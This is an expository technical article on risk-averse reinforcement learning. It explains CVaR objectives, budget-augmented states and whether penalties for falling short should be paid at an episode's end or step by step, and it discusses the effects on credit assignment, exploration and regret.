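# Sparse and per-step rewards in risk-averse reinforcement learning: effects on credit assignment and exploration

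## Returns, tail risk and learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Standard methods aim for the highest average total. Risk-averse reinforcement learning gives extra weight to bad outcomes, because in surgery, driving or finance a course of action with a good average can still occasionally end in disaster. A common risk-averse objective is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, for instance the worst 5%. A designer can turn CVaR into rewards for an agent by, for example, giving a single reward at the end of each attempt or spreading the same amount over the steps. The best behaviour is the same under both schemes, but an agent may find it more easily under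 one than the other.

### The decision problem

The environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward r for each state and action, a starting state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state and reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, lists poor state design among the things that can break this assumption. With CVaR, the obvious choice of state leaves out necessary information.

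In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) test their algorithms on a simulated robot crossing a grid of rough terrain. Each step has a cost of 1 for fuel, a crater has a cost of 10, and noise sometimes moves the robot in an unintended direction. Once the robot reaches the goal, it stays there and incurs no further cost.

A simplified version of the problem has two routes from the start S to the goal G. The short route takes three moves, passing through cells A and B. The ground at A is loose, so a robot leaving A slides into a crater C with probability 0.1 and otherwise reaches B. The climb from C to B gives a reward of −10, and every other move gives −1. The long route takes five moves over firm ground.

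A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Here the only real choice is at S. One run from start to goal is an episode, and the return of an episode is its total reward, usually discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the climb out of the crater, which is the third move, counts for 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 instead of 10. Discounting keeps the total finite in tasks that never end, but it also gives a late accident less weight than an early one. Both routes here end, so γ can be 1. The short route then has a return of −3 with probability 0.9 and −13 with probability 0.1. The long route always has a return of −5.

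The value function V gives the expected return from each state onward under a given policy. Values satisfy the Bellman equation, a recursion in which the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next move plus the discounted expected value of the state it leads to. For the short route, V(B) = −1 and V(C) = −10 − 1 = −11, so V(A) = −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−11) = −3 and V(S) = −1 − 3 = −4. The long route has a value of −5, so an agent that maximises the expected return takes the short one, despite a 10% chance of hitting a crater on each trip.

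### Estimating values from experience

Those calculations used the slip probability. An agent that does not know this probability has to estimate values from episodes, and there are two basic ways to do so.

Monte Carlo estimation waits until the episode is over. It then moves the estimate for each visited state towards G, the return that actually followed that state:

V(s) ← V(s) + β[G − V(s)]

where β is a step size between 0 and 1. Temporal-difference (TD) learning makes its update after every move. In place of the unknown remainder of the episode it uses the current estimate for the next state s′, a practice known as bootstrapping:

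V(s) ← V(s) + β[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose all estimates start at 0, the step size is ½, and the robot's first trip along the short route ends in the crater. The two methods learn quite different things from this trip.

| Cell | True value | Monte Carlo estimate | TD estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | −4 | −6.5 | −0.5 |
| A | −3 | −6 | −0.5 |
| C | −11 | −5.5 | −5 |
| B | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Monte Carlo has included the accident in the estimate for every cell on the way, and the estimates for S and A have overshot because the trip was unlucky. With TD, only the estimate for C reflects the accident so far. The estimate for A will reflect it the next time the robot slides from A into C, and the estimate for S will reflect it on a trip after that.

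TD does better later in learning. Once its estimate for A has settled near −3, every trip gives S a target close to −1 − 3 = −4, the correct value, whether or not the robot slips. The Monte Carlo target for S remains noisy, at −3 on nine trips in ten and −13 on one in ten. TD targets therefore vary less but contain the errors of other estimates, while Monte Carlo targets are correct on average but vary with everything that happens later in the episode. In practice, TD has usually learned faster in stochastic environments, though nobody has proved this in general.

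Values of states do not by themselves tell an agent what to do. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out, it is unclear how to get a policy out of V alone. The usual remedy is the action-value function Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. In the example Q(S, short) = −4 and Q(S, long) = −5, and the agent simply picks the larger. Q-learning estimates these numbers with a TD update that assumes the best known action will follow:

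Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Because of that maximum, the agent can learn the values of the best policy while it behaves differently, for instance while it tries random actions now and then. With a table of values and suitably shrinking step sizes, Q-learning converges to the correct values provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

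Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. After an episode, they make the actions taken more likely if the return was high, usually meaning above a baseline such as the average return, and less likely if it was low. If a robot picks each route half the time, its average return is −4.5. A clean trip on the short route returns 1.5 more than this baseline, and one with a slide returns 8.5 less. The short route averages 0.5 above the baseline, so the policy gradually comes to favour it, though any single update may shift the policy the wrong way. The simplest version uses complete returns, as Monte Carlo methods do. Actor–critic versions use a learned value function to judge actions sooner.

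### The average of the worst outcomes

As described, all of these methods maximise an expectation, which weights each outcome by its probability and gives no extra weight to very bad ones. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give the example of planning a surgeon's path to an organ, where the shortest path may run too close to an artery. CVaR, which they describe as a gold standard in banking regulation, is one way to build caution about such outcomes into the objective.

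Static CVaR at risk level α is the average of the worst fraction α of returns. "Static" means the measure applies once, to whole-episode returns, whereas nested risk measures apply again at each step. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks towards 0, CVaR approaches the worst possible return, so a smaller α means more risk aversion.

Take ten equally likely returns:

−20, −8, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10

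Their mean is 1. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of −20 and −8, so CVaR is −14. At α = 0.1, it is −20. If α does not correspond to a whole number of outcomes, the last one gets partial weight. At α = 0.25, the third-worst return, 1, gets half weight, so CVaR is (−20 − 8 + 0.5 × 1) / 2.5 = −11.

CVaR needs a careful definition for a list of discrete returns like this one. Godbout and Durand define the α-quantile as the smallest value such that at least a fraction α of returns are at or below it, which is −8 here, and define CVaR as the average of all the quantiles from level 0 up to α. Many texts use a shorter formula, the expected return given that the return is no higher than the α-quantile. The two definitions give the same result for continuous distributions. For discrete returns, the shorter formula's result depends on which quantile is chosen, because at α = 0.2 any number from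 −8 to 1 splits the list in the right proportion. Someone who takes 1 as the quantile and averages every return up to and including it gets −9. Discrete returns are common in practice because they arise whenever an analyst works from scenarios or a finite sample, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory of CVaR to cover them.

Another way of writing CVaR avoids the quantile altogether, and most of the algorithms that matter for the timing of rewards start from it:

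CVaR = max over η of { η − E[max(0, η − return)] / α }

The number η is a threshold. The expression max(0, η − return) is the shortfall, the amount by which a return misses the threshold, and it is zero for returns above it. For the ten returns with η = −8, only −20 falls short, by 12. The expected shortfall is 12/10 = 1.2, dividing by 0.2 gives 6, and −8 − 6 = −14, as before. Other thresholds do no better:

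| Threshold η | Expected shortfall | η − expected shortfall / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | −20 |
| −10 | 1.0 | −15 |
| −8 | 1.2 | −14 |
| 1 | 3.0 | −14 |
| 2 | 3.3 | −14.5 |

Raising η by one unit adds 1 to the first term, but it also adds one unit of shortfall for every return already below η, which subtracts (fraction of returns below η) / α. Raising η therefore increases the total while that fraction is smaller than α and decreases it once the fraction is larger. Between −8 and 1 the fraction is exactly 0.2, equal to α, so the two changes cancel and every η in this range gives the maximum, −14.

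CVaR can reverse the choice of route. At α = 0.2, the short route's tail is half trips through the crater (−13) and half clean trips (−3), which gives a CVaR of −8. The long route has a CVaR of −5 at every risk level, so the risk-averse robot takes the long route. The two routes tie at α = 0.5, and above that the short route has the higher CVaR. Muni and colleagues find a similar switch in their larger grid, where the robot starts to prefer the longer, safer route at an α of around 0.5 to 0.6.

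### Paying at the end or along the way

The threshold formula matters for learning because it lets the agent maximise an expectation again. Muni and colleagues use it to split the search for the best policy into two parts. For a fixed η, the agent maximises the expected value of min(0, return − η), which is the negative of the shortfall. An outer search then optimises η, which is a single number.

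The best route in the inner search depends on η. If the robot above uses η = −3, every trip on the long route falls short of η by 2, while the short route falls short by 10 one time in ten, or 1 on average. The short route has the smaller average shortfall, so the inner search selects it, and the formula gives −3 − 1/0.2 = −8. With η = −5, the long route has no shortfall and the formula gives −5. Since −5 is higher than −8, the outer search selects η = −5 and therefore the long route.

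A remaining difficulty is that the shortfall depends on the total reward. Two robots in cell B might both have a threshold of −5. One came straight from A with a total of −2, so it can lose 3 more before reaching the threshold. The other came through the crater with a total of −12, so it is already 7 below. If B offered a choice between a steady move and a gamble, their best choices might well differ, even though they are in the same cell. The standard solution is to add a running budget to the state. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) treats the remaining budget as a sufficient statistic, meaning that the agent needs to remember nothing else about the past.

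With that memory in place, the designer still has to choose when to penalize the agent for the shortfall. The second robot will finish with a return of −13, which is 8 below the threshold. The environment could give no reward until the robot reaches the goal and then give −8. Or it could give −7 for the climb out of the crater, when the return first drops below −5, and −1 for the last move. The total is −8 either way, and a trip with no shortfall gets no penalty in both cases. An agent that already knew the whole environment would have no reason to prefer either scheme.

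The timing of rewards may matter to an agent that is still learning. Muni and colleagues argue that a single reward at the end of an episode delays feedback, even when the environment's own rewards are informative at every step. They argue that this delay makes it harder for the agent to find informative outcomes (exploration) and to work out which earlier actions caused them (credit assignment). The argument is plausible, but their main experiments compare the per-step version with a risk-neutral policy and do not include the version with a single final reward. These experiments therefore leave open whether timing matters to a learner when the same risk information can arrive at the end or along the way, and if it does, whether the reason is better credit assignment or better exploration.

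## How the augmented state moves the whole risk signal to the end of an episode

### Why the best action depends on past rewards

The robot in cell B has only one move, so its total so far makes no difference to what it does. In *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) construct a small problem in which the total does matter. The first step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses between a safe action that pays 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The aim is to maximise the CVaR of the undiscounted total at α = 0.25.

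| Second action | Returns (probability) | CVaR at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.5 (1/2), 1.5 (1/2) | 0.5 |
| Always gamble | 0 (1/8), 1 (1/8), 1.5 (3/8), 2.5 (3/8) | 0.5 |
| Gamble after 0, safe after 1 | 0 (1/8), 1.5 (7/8) | 0.75 |

The environment is in the same state at the second step whether the first reward was 0 or 1, so a policy that depends only on that state can achieve a CVaR of at most 0.5. Randomising lowers the CVaR, to 0.375 for an agent that picks each action half the time.

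The threshold formula explains why a risk-averse agent should gamble after a bad start and play safe after a good one. The best threshold here is η = 1.5, so an agent that received 0 still needs 1.5. The safe action always leaves it 1 short, while the gamble leaves it 1.5 short a quarter of the time, for an average shortfall of 0.375. An agent that received 1 needs only 0.5 more, which is exactly the reward from the safe action.

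The agent still needs memory even if it recalculates CVaR at the second step. At α = 0.25, the gamble alone has a CVaR of 0, because the worst quarter of its outcomes are all zeros, while the safe action has a CVaR of 0.5. An agent that recalculated with the same α would therefore always choose the safe action and end up with an overall CVaR of 0.5. The plan that was best at the start no longer looks best halfway through, which is called time inconsistency.

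### Bäuerle and Ott's solution

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, solved the problem by keeping track of the threshold instead of the risk level. "Average value-at-risk" is another name for CVaR. Bäuerle and Ott minimise costs, but the same argument applies to rewards.

The split described earlier comes from their work: an inner search finds the best policy for a fixed η, and an outer search compares values of η. With a starting budget z = −η, the inner search maximises

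E[min(0, return + z)]

After one step the agent has received a reward r, and the return equals r + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next state onward. Substituting this gives

return + z = r + z + γG′ = γ[G′ + (z + r)/γ]

The bracket has the same form as the left-hand side, with G′ in place of the return and a new budget z′ = (z + r)/γ in place of z. Since γ is positive, it can move outside the minimum:

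min(0, return + z) = γ min(0, G′ + z′)

So the problem from the next step onward is the same kind of problem with a different budget. Let v(s, z) be the best achievable expected value from state s with budget z. It satisfies a Bellman equation:

v(s, z) = max over a of γ E[v(s′, (z + r)/γ)]

When the episode is over, v = min(0, z). The last step is the outer search, which picks the threshold:

best CVaR = max over η of { η + v(s₀, −η)/α }

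As Bäuerle and Ott point out, this solution does not have the time inconsistency described above, because the rest of the plan stays optimal for the updated threshold.

Dividing by γ keeps the budget in the units of the current step. After t updates, the budget is the starting budget plus the discounted rewards so far, all divided by γᵗ. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call this quantity the "stock" and use it for a wider range of objectives than CVaR. They credit the idea to Bäuerle and Ott and note that Kreps had outlined something similar for the undiscounted case in 1977.

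In the two-step problem with η = 1.5, the budget starts at −1.5. A first reward of 0 leaves it there, and a first reward of 1 raises it to −0.5. The best expected values from those two points are −0.375 and 0, which average −0.1875. The formula then gives 1.5 − 0.1875/0.25 = 0.75, the value in the first table. Other thresholds lead to different policies and lower values:

| Threshold η | Best action after 0 | Best action after 1 | Expected shortfall | η − expected shortfall / 0.25 |
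|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Safe | Either | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.67 | Either | Either | 0.083 | 0.33 |
| 1 | Gamble | Either | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | Gamble | Safe | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Gamble | Gamble | 0.5625 | −0.25 |

The last column falls before it rises to its maximum. This can happen because the policy changes with η; it could not happen with a single fixed policy. A search that moved uphill in small steps from η = 0.5 would stop where it started, so the outer search has to cover the whole range. Bäuerle and Ott warn about this and note that each trial value of η requires solving a complete decision problem. An algorithm that computes v for a grid of budgets at once avoids this repetition.

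They also applied the method to a gambler who starts with a capital of 5 and may bet any part of it in each of five games, with an 80% chance of winning each one. At α = 0.877, the best policy is to stake everything every time, which leaves the gambler with either 160 or nothing. At α = 0.025, the best policy is never to bet. In between, the gambler bets more cautiously. At α = 0.508, the method's policy has an estimated CVaR of 12.31, compared with 5 for never betting and 0 for staking everything.

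### Where the reward went

For an ordinary expected return, the Bellman equation has a reward term:

V(s) = max over a of E[r + γV(s′)]

In Bäuerle and Ott's equation, the environment's reward appears only in the update of the budget. The augmented problem is still an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, but its reward is zero at every step until the end, when the agent receives min(0, final budget). Bäuerle and Ott state that their model has only a terminal cost and no running cost.

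This is what happens when the robot slides into the crater, with η = −5 and no discounting, so that the budget starts at 5:

| Move | Environment's reward | Budget after the move | Terminal-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| A to C | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| C to B | −10 | −7 | 0 |
| B to G | −1 | −8 | −8 |

The climb out of the crater exceeds the whole budget, but the agent receives the entire penalty on its last move, which was an ordinary one.

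Discounting also makes the final reward large. With γ = 0.9, dividing the budget by γ fifty times multiplies it by about 194. An episode whose discounted return is 2 below the threshold would then end with a reward of about −388. Discounted back to the start, this is −2 again, so the objective is correct, but a learning algorithm must handle numbers of very different sizes.

Later work has mostly kept this form. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* uses a fixed number of undiscounted steps, and the shortfall again appears only as a terminal condition. Wang and colleagues extend the construction to a family of risk measures that includes CVaR, with an augmented reward of zero at every step before the last. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) defines the value of an augmented state as its expected terminal shortfall.

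### When there is no last step

If an episode never ends, the agent never receives the terminal reward. Muni and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.5 and a starting budget of 0. The agent receives rewards of 1, −3 and 1, then stays forever in a state with zero reward. Its budget goes from 0 to 2, −2, −2, −4 and −8, and keeps doubling. The discounted return is 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, so the agent falls short by 0.25, but the terminal-only reward is 0 at every step.

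The objective is still well defined, because the budget discounted back to the start equals −0.25 from the third reward onward and therefore has a limit. But there is no step at which to apply the penalty. In many tasks this is easy to fix. For example, nothing further can happen once the robot reaches G, so a programmer can end the episode and apply the penalty there.

For tasks with no natural end, one can end the episode after n steps and give the risk signal then. Bäuerle and Ott prove that when rewards are never positive, stopping early changes the best expected shortfall by at most γⁿc/(1 − γ), where c is the largest possible size of a one-step reward. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, fifty steps bring this bound down to about 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the same accuracy takes about 750 steps, so the agent waits a long time for the signal when γ is close to 1.

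A second difficulty is that the Bellman equation has more than one solution when there is no last step, because v = 0 for every state and budget also satisfies it. In an episode that ends, the condition v = min(0, z) at the last step determines v at all earlier steps.

Muni and colleagues prove that zero is the only bounded solution. Suppose some bounded function v satisfies the equation, and let M be the smallest number that |v| never exceeds. The right-hand side is γ times an average of values of v, so its absolute value is at most γM. The left-hand side is v, so M ≤ γM. Since γ is below 1, M must be 0.

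The true value function escapes this proof because it is unbounded. The further the budget is below zero, the larger the expected shortfall, without limit. Bäuerle and Ott therefore look for solutions only in a restricted class of functions. In terms of rewards, a function in this class

- never decreases as z increases, and never changes by more than z does;
- is zero once the budget is too large for any sequence of rewards to use up;
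- equals z plus a constant that depends only on the state when z is negative.

The last condition relies on rewards never being positive, which means that an agent that has fallen below its threshold stays below it and every further loss counts in full. Within this class, the equation has only one solution, the correct one, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to it.

The result of repeated updates depends heavily on the function they start from. In a world with one state, one action and a reward that is always 0, the true value is v = min(0, z), and updates that start from this function leave it unchanged. Suppose they start instead from the same function cut off at −10, so that no value is lower. With γ = 0.9, the first update moves the cut-off to −9, the second moves it to −8.1, and after fifty updates it is at about −0.05. The values shrink towards zero everywhere, including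 at budgets where they were initially correct.

Bounded functions are hard to avoid in practice because a finite table of budgets can hold only bounded values. Muni and colleagues say it is unclear how to enforce the restrictions in Q-learning or with function approximation, such as a neural network in place of the table. The problem is probably easier than this suggests, because a designer could store min(0, z) separately and have the algorithm learn only the remainder, which is bounded. Their redistributed reward in effect does this. Tasks with a fixed last step do not have this difficulty, so only the delay remains.

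### Missing information and a silent reward

With CVaR, the agent usually gets feedback throughout the episode. Only the augmented reward, which the agent is supposed to maximise, stays at zero until the end. The agent observes the environment's own reward after every move and can calculate its new budget exactly. In the crater example, it observes the −10 and the fall of its budget from 3 to −7 as they happen.

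In other problems the learner never sees the per-step rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies a learner that receives only the sum of the rewards for each episode. A robot learning this way would know that its trip scored −13, but would have to compare many trips to find out that the climb was the heavily penalized part. The paper's algorithms do this by estimating the reward for each state and action with least squares. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021), the learner receives even less information, only a binary label such as "good" or "bad" at the end of each episode.

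Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, asked how much it helps such a learner to get feedback more often. They divide an episode of H steps into m equal segments and give feedback after each one. They measure performance by regret, the total expected reward that the learner loses, compared with the best policy, while it is learning. If the feedback is the sum of the rewards in the segment, more segments make little difference. If it is a thumbs up or down, the bound on regret contains the factor

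exp(H × r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest possible reward for one step. If H × r_max is 20, this factor is about 22,000 with one segment and about 2.7 with ten. Over a long segment, the total is often so high or so low that the thumb nearly always points the same way, and the learner can hardly tell a good action from a bad one.

The result for sums implies that even a learner that cannot see individual rewards may gain little from more frequent feedback, if it knows that the total is a sum and can work out the parts. A CVaR learner already sees the individual rewards, so it can reuse a recorded episode under budgets that it never had, which would be impossible if it saw only the final penalty. The trip through the crater returned −13, so it would have ended with a penalty of 8 from a starting budget of 5, and with no penalty from a starting budget of 13. Muni and colleagues use this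 in their Q-learning algorithm, which updates the values for every budget on a grid (about 5,000 in their experiments) after each move.

For some algorithms, having no reward before the last step seems to be harmless. The algorithm in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* estimates transition probabilities from counts and calculates values backwards from the last step, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The budget changes by a known formula, so the algorithm does not need to learn it. If returns have a continuous distribution whose density does not get too low, the algorithm's regret with the terminal-only equation is within logarithmic factors of the best that any algorithm can guarantee. The delay does not matter because the backward calculation starts from the final reward.

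Q-learning and policy-gradient methods usually have no such model and rely on the reward they receive, so the delay could affect them more. Wang and colleagues trained three policy-gradient methods with neural networks on their two-step problem, using the terminal-only reward. All three reached the best CVaR of 0.75. They tended to stall at around 2,000 training steps with a policy that ignored the first reward, then found the better policy at around 8,000. An agent can therefore learn from the terminal-only reward, but an experiment with only two steps per episode is a very weak test of the effects of a long delay.

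### Whether CVaR itself causes the delay

Muni and colleagues argue that the sparse reward comes from Bäuerle and Ott's choice of value function, and that static CVaR does not require it. Kim and Min (2026) argue similarly in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* that many earlier methods treat CVaR as one indivisible reward at the end of the episode, which makes individual actions hard to judge and value estimates noisy. They attribute the problem to the shortfall, which they say is not separable across time steps.

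That description is correct for an agent that sees only the environment's state. A reward of −10 can add anything from 0 to 10 to the final shortfall, depending on what else happens in the episode. It stops being correct once the agent keeps a running total. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, show this with a telescoping sum. Let x₀, x₁, …, x_T be the running total at each step, and let f be any function of the final total. Then

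f(x_T) − f(x₀) = [f(x₁) − f(x₀)] + [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] + … + [f(x_T) − f(x_{T−1})]

Each bracket depends only on the total so far and the latest reward, so the environment can give it as a reward immediately. For the trip through the crater, the brackets come to 0, 0, −7 and −1. The same method works for CVaR and every other static risk measure that equals the minimum, over some parameters, of the expected value of a function of the total cost. Chávez and Li add that the method extends to infinite horizons without restricting the functions to a special class.

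The claim is therefore right about timing. CVaR requires the agent to remember the total, but once it does, CVaR does not force the reward to wait until the end. Giving the reward earlier does not help in two cases. First, if the environment gives no reward until the end, all the brackets before the last reward are zero as well. Second, roughly a fraction 1 − α of episodes end with no shortfall, which Kim and Min point out when explaining why the terminal-only method needs so many episodes. This happens because CVaR depends only on the tail, so it would be true whenever the penalty was applied.

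## Credit assignment when the reward comes late

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused an observed outcome. Muni and colleagues say that the sparse rewards in Bäuerle and Ott's formulation make this a problem. In the crater example, the terminal-only reward puts the whole penalty of 8 on the robot's last move, from B to G, to which it had no alternative. The robot's only decision was its choice of route at S, three moves earlier.

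*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" and asked how to divide the credit among them. The survey defines credit assignment as estimating, from experience, how much an action influences an outcome. An optimal action can still deserve no credit. For example, if the first move of a game decides the result, every later move is optimal because none can change it.

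A common measure of an action's influence is its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which compares the action's expected return with the average under the agent's policy. If the robot picks its route by tossing a coin, the short route has an advantage of 0.5 and the long route −0.5. The move from B to G has an advantage of 0, no matter how large the penalty that comes with it.

### Sparse and delayed rewards

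A sparse reward is zero on almost all steps, while a delayed reward arrives long after the action that caused it. Pignatelli and colleagues note that researchers often confuse the two, although either can occur without the other.

A robot that crosses mostly flat ground and loses 10 points whenever it drives into a pothole has a sparse reward, but each penalty immediately follows the mistake. A heating controller that gets a score every minute for the room's temperature has a dense reward, but if the radiators take half an hour to warm the room, each score mostly reflects a setting from half an hour earlier. In the key-to-door task, a standard test, the reward is both sparse and delayed. The agent must pick up a key and, much later, use it to open a door to reach the reward.

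The terminal-only reward is sparse by construction, but its delay depends on when the losses happen. If a loss at step 10 of a 1,000-step episode uses up the budget, the penalty comes 990 steps later.

Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a delay. In the key-to-door task, the key is useless until the agent has done several other things. In other tasks, the outcome is already settled, but the agent receives the reward for it later. The crater trip involves both. The climb settles 7 of the penalty's 8 points, because rewards in this problem are never positive, so the robot cannot win the loss back. Applying those 7 points immediately would remove the wait after the climb, but not the two moves between the choice of route at S and the climb.

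The survey also gives a measure of sparsity based on information rather than the number of zero rewards. For each state, it compares the distribution of the remaining return after a particular action with the distribution before the agent chooses. If the two are nearly the same for every state, action and policy, actions carry almost no information about the return. By this measure, a CVaR problem is equally sparse whether the penalty comes at the end or along the way, because in any augmented state the remaining returns under the two schemes differ only by min(0, z), which the agent already knows. Giving the penalty along the way can therefore shorten the delay, but it doesn't make decisive actions more common.

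All of this concerns outcomes that have already occurred in the agent's experience. Making them occur is the task of exploration.

### A payment at the end of thirty steps

One example is a chain of 30 states with one move from each to the next. The first 29 moves give no reward and the last gives a reward of 1. There is no discounting, so every state has a true value of 1. All value estimates start at 0.

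With one-step TD and a step size of 1, the first episode changes only the estimate for the last state. The target for every earlier state comes from the next state's estimate, which is still 0 at that point. The second episode corrects the estimate for the second-to-last state, and the first state's estimate doesn't reflect the reward until episode 30.

Smaller step sizes make this much slower, because each update moves a state's estimate only part of the way toward the next state's estimate, which is itself incomplete. After n episodes with step size β, the estimate for a state that is k moves from the end equals the probability of getting at least k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability β. For the first state, k is 30.

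| Step size | One-step TD: episodes until the first state's estimate reaches 0.5 | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 1 |
| 0.1 | about 300 | 7 |

Monte Carlo has no such lag, because it moves every state's value estimate towards the actual return after each episode. But nothing in this chain is random, so the example doesn't show the disadvantage of Monte Carlo.

Suppose that on each of the 30 moves the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between a careful action that costs nothing and a careless one that costs 1, and that it receives the total cost at the end. A single choice changes the total by 1, while the other 29 make it vary with a standard deviation of about 2.7. To judge the choice at one step, the agent can compare its average total in episodes where it was careful at that step with its average in episodes where it was careless. After 116 episodes, the standard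 error of this comparison is still 0.5, half the size of the effect. If the agent received each cost immediately and knew that its choices had no later consequences, one trial of each action would be enough.

Immediate costs also help an agent that does not know this. A Monte Carlo target counts only the rewards that follow an action, so the target for the last choice contains one cost and that for an average choice about 15. With a single reward at the end, every target contains all 30 costs. An agent that keeps a running total, as a CVaR agent does, can subtract the earlier costs, but the later ones remain in the target.

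### Multi-step returns

Multi-step returns are a compromise between the two methods. The target uses n actual rewards and then the current estimate for the state that the agent has reached:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

One-step TD is the case n = 1, and Monte Carlo is the case where n covers the rest of the episode. The last column of this table is for a chain where each reward also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

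| Rewards in the target (n) | Episodes until the payment reaches the start, step size 1 | Standard deviation of the noise in the first state's target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 1 | 5.5 |

The best n varies by task because it depends on how noisy the rewards are and how wrong the current estimates are. Longer targets also cause a problem for Q-learning, which is meant to learn about the best policy while the agent follows a different one. A ten-step target depends on the agent's next nine actions, some of which may be exploratory.

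An agent can average the n-step returns over all n instead of choosing one, with weights that are multiplied by λ for each extra step. Eligibility traces do this without storing the episode. Each visit to a state sets a trace, which is then multiplied by γλ at each step, and every TD error updates all states in proportion to their traces. In the first episode on the chain, the estimate for the first state changes 4.7% as much as the estimate for the last state with λ = 0.9, and 23% as much with λ = 0.95.

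Traces give more credit to recent actions, on the assumption that these are more likely to have caused the reward. Suppose an agent in the key-to-door task picks up the key, wanders for 100 moves and then opens the door. With λ = 0.9 and no discounting, picking up the key gets about 1/42,000 of the update that opening the door gets, while the last pointless moves get nearly as much as opening the door. Pignatelli and colleagues consider recency a plausible guide when the policy is already good, since a good policy wastes few moves, but a poor guide early in training. Some methods instead learn from whole episodes how to divide the return among the steps.

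### Learning from one score per episode

The chain shows that some algorithms are slow when the reward comes late, but not that the problem itself is harder. To find out whether it is, theorists have asked how many episodes a learner needs if it sees only one score per episode.

The learner that Efroni and colleagues study sees only the sum of the rewards, but it can work out some of the individual rewards by comparing episodes. In the crater example, the two possible trips on the short route total −3 and −13 and differ only in the climb, so the climb's reward must be −10. The learner cannot separate the rewards of the other three moves, because they always occur together on this route. It does not need to, since no policy can take one of them without the others.

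With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, the best achievable regret with per-step rewards grows as H√(SAK), ignoring logarithmic factors. Efroni and colleagues prove a regret bound of S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K for an algorithm that sees only each episode's total reward and does not know the transition probabilities in advance. This is larger by a factor of S^(3/2)A√H. Some of the gap may come from the algorithm, since they attribute a factor of √(SA) to a sampling method they chose to keep the computation feasible. They leave open whether a better method could remove the rest.

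Chatterji and colleagues get a similar result for a single good-or-bad label per episode. They assume the probability of "good" is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the episode's features. Regret again grows with the square root of the number of episodes and polynomially with S, A and H. The bound also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the weights, because the logistic curve is almost flat when the sum is very high or very low. As with CVaR, the best policy may need to remember the past. The logistic function is nonlinear, so the value of one more point depends on how many the agent already has, as it does under min(0, return − η).

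*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) considers a learner with a fixed set of recorded episodes. The paper's bound depends on how well the recordings cover the behaviour of the policy the learner wants to evaluate, which can be measured at each step or over whole episodes. Suppose the recorded agent tossed a coin to choose between two actions at each of 30 steps, and its actions did not affect the state. A policy that always takes the first action takes it twice as often as the recorded agent did at every step, so the mismatch at each step is only a factor of 2. But the full sequence of 30 first actions appears in only about one in a billion recorded episodes.

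A score for a whole episode seems to require coverage of whole sequences. Jia and colleagues prove that step-by-step coverage is enough. If C is the largest step-by-step mismatch and the learner has n episodes, its error in estimating a policy's return is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of reward functions that the learner considers possible and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For a given accuracy, the number of episodes this bound requires grows with H³.

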